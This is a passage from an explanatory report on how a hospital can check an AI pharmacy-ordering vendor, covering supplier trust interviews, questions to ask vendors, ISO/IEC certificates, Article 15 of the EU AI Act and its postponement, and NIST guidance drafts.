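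Companies further along the chain have similar trouble checking their suppliers. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, most of them in technology companies. Ten described having to take other companies' compliance on blind faith. One said that even after visiting a data centre and examining its systems, a customer still has to trust that it is secure. This participant therefore couldn't assure clients that the company's own AI systems were secure.

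Only one person made that last point, but it applies widely because a vendor can't pass on assurance it never received. Buying data raises the same problem. Four participants worried about sellers who falsely claim that people have consented to the use of their data. A buyer who receives one merged data set may be unable to tell which records are covered by consent.

The participants also disagreed about who should be responsible for a product. Those in marketing and business development tended to hold outside suppliers or the compliance department responsible, while technical staff talked more about weaknesses in the system. Under the EU's AI Act, the main responsibility falls on the "provider", whoever builds or modifies a system and puts it on the market. For the pharmacy assistant, the provider would be the vendor, not the company that trained the model.

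McCormack and colleagues found their participants through professional contacts and interviewed no machine-learning engineers. The interviews give a better picture of how companies govern AI than of how they build it.

### What the hospital should ask the vendor

In BSI's 2023 interviews, participants said that buyers need to know what to ask for. A hospital's questions to a vendor are most useful if the hospital also knows what it will do when the vendor can't answer.

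| Question | Evidence to request | If the vendor can't provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Which models, data and outside services does the assistant use? | A dated list, with versions and suppliers | Limit what data the assistant can send out |
| How will we learn of a change to the model, and what will you retest? | A notice period in the contract, and the test results from the last change | Have a pharmacist approve every order after an update |
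| On which orders did you test the assistant? | Results for each high-risk medicine, including the failures | Run a trial on the hospital's own past orders |
| What could someone do who can send the assistant any email? | Results of attack tests, and the limits that the software enforces | Let the assistant draft orders but not submit them |
| What happens if your model provider's service stops? | The record of a recent exercise | Keep a manual procedure that doesn't depend on that provider |
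| Who receives our data, how long do they keep it, and do they train on it? | A diagram of where the data goes, and the matching contract terms | Remove patient details before the assistant reads the records |
| How soon will you report a fault or an attack, and who pays for the damage? | A named contact, a time limit and a liability clause | Don't use the assistant for high-risk medicines |

Engineers call the list in the first row an AI bill of materials. BSI belongs to a consortium that is developing one, the Trustable AI Bill of Materials, as part of a British government initiative. If researchers announce a flaw in a model, a hospital with such a list can quickly find out which of its products contain that model. The list doesn't show whether any component is good, and it goes out of date unless the vendor updates it with every change.

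Notice periods have to leave enough time for everyone in the supply chain to test a change. If the provider gives the vendor 30 days' notice of a new model and the vendor needs 20 days to retest the assistant, the hospital has at most ten days for its own checks. With only 14 days' notice, the vendor can't finish its tests before the change. The hospital should therefore ask how much notice the vendor gets from the provider, as well as how much the vendor will give the hospital.

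A single hospital has little power to make a large model provider disclose more, but hospitals can share the work of checking a vendor. If 20 hospitals each spend five days on the same vendor, they use 100 days in total. A joint review that takes 15 days, followed by one day of local checks at each hospital, uses 35. The local checks still matter because hospitals differ. For example, only one of them may have a children's ward.

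The hospital won't be able to get some information, but it can respond by giving the assistant less authority. Even if it doesn't know how the provider trained the model, it can stop the assistant from changing delivery addresses. The hospital also needs to tell the vendor if the pharmacy plans to stop checking deliveries or use the assistant on a new ward, because the vendor's earlier tests may no longer apply.

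The hospital should also ask its existing suppliers some of these questions. The National Law Review's discussion of draft US guidance on AI and cybersecurity points out that outside tools and services increasingly include AI. A routine update may add AI to a stock program that had none when the hospital bought it.

### What a certificate covers

A vendor may answer several of these questions by showing a certificate. The two most important standards here are ISO/IEC 27001, for information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), for AI. Both are management-system standards, which set requirements for how an organisation runs its work. ISO/IEC 27001 requires a company to identify the risks to its information, assign responsibility for them, choose protections, check whether these work and keep improving them. ISO/IEC 42001 takes a similar approach to developing and using AI.

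Neither certificate gives an error rate for a product. An auditor who certifies the vendor under ISO/IEC 42001 may confirm that it has a procedure for retesting the assistant after each change of model, but the assistant could still fail those tests. A product test could show that one version made no dangerous errors in 3,000 orders, but it would not show whether anyone will test the next version.

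UL 3115 (2026), from the American product-safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories, is closer to a product test. Gao and colleagues describe it as a framework for evaluating physical products that contain AI, such as medical devices, and digital ones, such as customer-service applications. It covers robustness, privacy, bias and transparency, and evaluators are meant to use it alongside existing standards for the type of product.

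One participant in the interviews by McCormack and colleagues said nobody should use ISO/IEC 27001 for AI, because it is a "point-in-time" standard and doesn't address AI-specific threats. Three of the 15 participants thought ISO standards were no longer enough and wanted real-time technical checks. Their criticism is reasonable for products that keep changing. If the provider of an AI assistant replaces its model every three months, and a laboratory tests the assistant once a year just after a replacement, the result describes the current model for only three months of the year.

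That example is a product test, though, and the complaint applies less to a management system. A certified retesting procedure remains relevant when the model changes, because it was written for such changes. ISO/IEC 27001 also requires continuous monitoring and improvement, and auditors normally return every year during a certificate's three-year life. McCormack and colleagues cite research on banks that credits the standard with better risk management and incident response. Because each company draws up its own list of risks, a vendor can add prompt injection without waiting for a new edition of the standard, but the vendor and the auditor may both fail to think of it.

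Auditors can also fail to notice that staff often skip a procedure. Suppose the vendor changes the assistant 36 times in a year and does not retest it after four of those changes. An auditor who reads the records of eight randomly chosen changes has about a 35 per cent chance of seeing none of the four. Software that recorded every change alongside its test results would reveal all four, which is a good argument for the continuous checks that some participants wanted.

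The participants' more serious criticism was about incentives. Companies pay their own auditors, and two participants described financial pressure on auditors to approve the companies. In some cases the auditor discussed problems with the company before writing the official report. Employees' bonuses could depend on passing, and auditors often focused more on whether documents existed than on their quality.

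Deng and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which a company adopts the required procedures without changing what it does. They cite research on American personnel departments, which responded to anti-discrimination law by building up formal procedures that could become detached from real reform. Continuous measurement wouldn't remove this problem, because a vendor can choose to measure whatever its product does well.

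Certificates are still worth having if buyers read them closely. The hospital should check that the certificate's scope includes the team that builds the assistant, and ask for the auditor's findings on model changes. It should also ask for recent test results from the version now in use. The certificate and the tests could then support different claims in an assurance case.

Demand for outside checks seems to be growing. In BSI's survey, 26 per cent of leaders said their organisation was taking steps to align with ISO/IEC 42001, though alignment requires less than certification. Fifty-four per cent said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation had validated them. Whether validation justifies that trust depends on what the validator examined.

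### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will regulate some of these questions for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's page on the Act's *Article 15*, such a system must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. Its instructions for use must state how accurate it is and by what measure. It should be resilient to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and protected against attacks such as poisoned data, poisoned models and inputs crafted to fool it.

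The Act uses some of these terms differently from ISO/IEC. It treats backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, but they fit better under resilience as TS 5723 defines it. A vendor that sorts its evidence by the ISO/IEC definitions will need to look under both robustness and resilience to show that it complies with the Act.

The requirement to state accuracy would help a buyer who has been told only that 99.9 per cent of orders are correct. But the word "appropriate" doesn't specify how accurate or secure the vendor's product has to be. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and in related ones for general-purpose models.

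Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. Once the EU has listed a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Other standards can help with the engineering but don't carry that legal benefit by themselves. One example is the baseline security requirements for AI models and systems that ETSI, a European standards body, published in 2025. Another is ISO/IEC 27090, which is designed as guidance on security threats to AI, so it doesn't set requirements that an auditor could certify against.

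Article 15 does not yet bind anyone. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them. This first formal set of amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new dates depend on the kind of system, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains.

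| High-risk system | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Systems embedded in products that EU product-safety law covers | 2 August 2028 | 24 months |

The delay was partly meant to give companies the standards and guidelines before the duties began, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. That is sensible, because a company that had to comply first might have spent heavily on tests that a later standard didn't accept. But buyers must wait longer for a legal minimum. Deng and colleagues also found that companies often hire staff and write policies because they expect regulation, so the delay could lead some to put off this work.

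Buyers can fill part of the gap with contracts. If a company signs a three-year contract for a stand-alone high-risk system in January 2027, Article 15 will apply for about 25 of the 36 months. The contract should settle who will pay for any changes needed to comply. It should also cover the Act's grace period, which exempts many systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. The two sides could easily disagree about whether a new model counts as such a change.

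The pharmacy assistant may not be high-risk. A program that only reorders stock doesn't clearly belong in either group, although one that chose medicines for individual patients might. A hospital therefore can't assume that the law will require the vendor to provide the evidence it needs, but it can copy the useful parts of Article 15 into its contract, starting with a statement of the assistant's accuracy for each high-risk medicine.

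### NIST's revisions and drafts

In the United States, NIST's guidance is voluntary, but companies can write it into their contracts. NIST is now revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. NIST's summary of the instruction doesn't mention harmful bias, which the 2023 version covers under fairness, so it is unclear whether that part will change. A hospital that cites the framework in a contract should name the 2023 version or copy the requirements it wants to keep into the contract.

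NIST is also adapting its cybersecurity guidance to AI. It scheduled a workshop in January 2026 on the preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile, which applies its general cybersecurity framework to AI. It is preparing "control overlays" that adapt its existing catalogue of security controls to AI systems. This approach suits products like the pharmacy assistant, which need both ordinary security controls and defences against attacks on the model.

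A third project concerns critical infrastructure, meaning essential services such as power, water and health care. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a concept note that NIST issued on 7 April, set out plans for a profile to help the operators of these services manage the risks of AI. The profile would also help operators explain their requirements to developers and suppliers in terms that those companies can act on. This would address a recurring problem in studies of practitioners, which is that vendors can't meet requirements their customers haven't managed to express.

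The note's examples of features that could make a system more trustworthy include bills of materials that let people trace a recommendation, monitoring for conditions in which engineers have not verified the system, and software that degrades gracefully while alerting a supervisor. The planned profile would also cover fail-safe operation and the need for deterministic behaviour (the same output for the same input). The pharmacy could partly meet that need by leaving its urgent reordering to a fixed rule.

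The concept note is an outline that sets no error rates, tests or deadlines, so a vendor can't yet claim to comply with the profile. NIST invited operators to comment on how they use AI, what confuses them and where existing guidance falls short. A hospital could say, for example, how much notice it needs before a supplier changes the model that orders its insulin.
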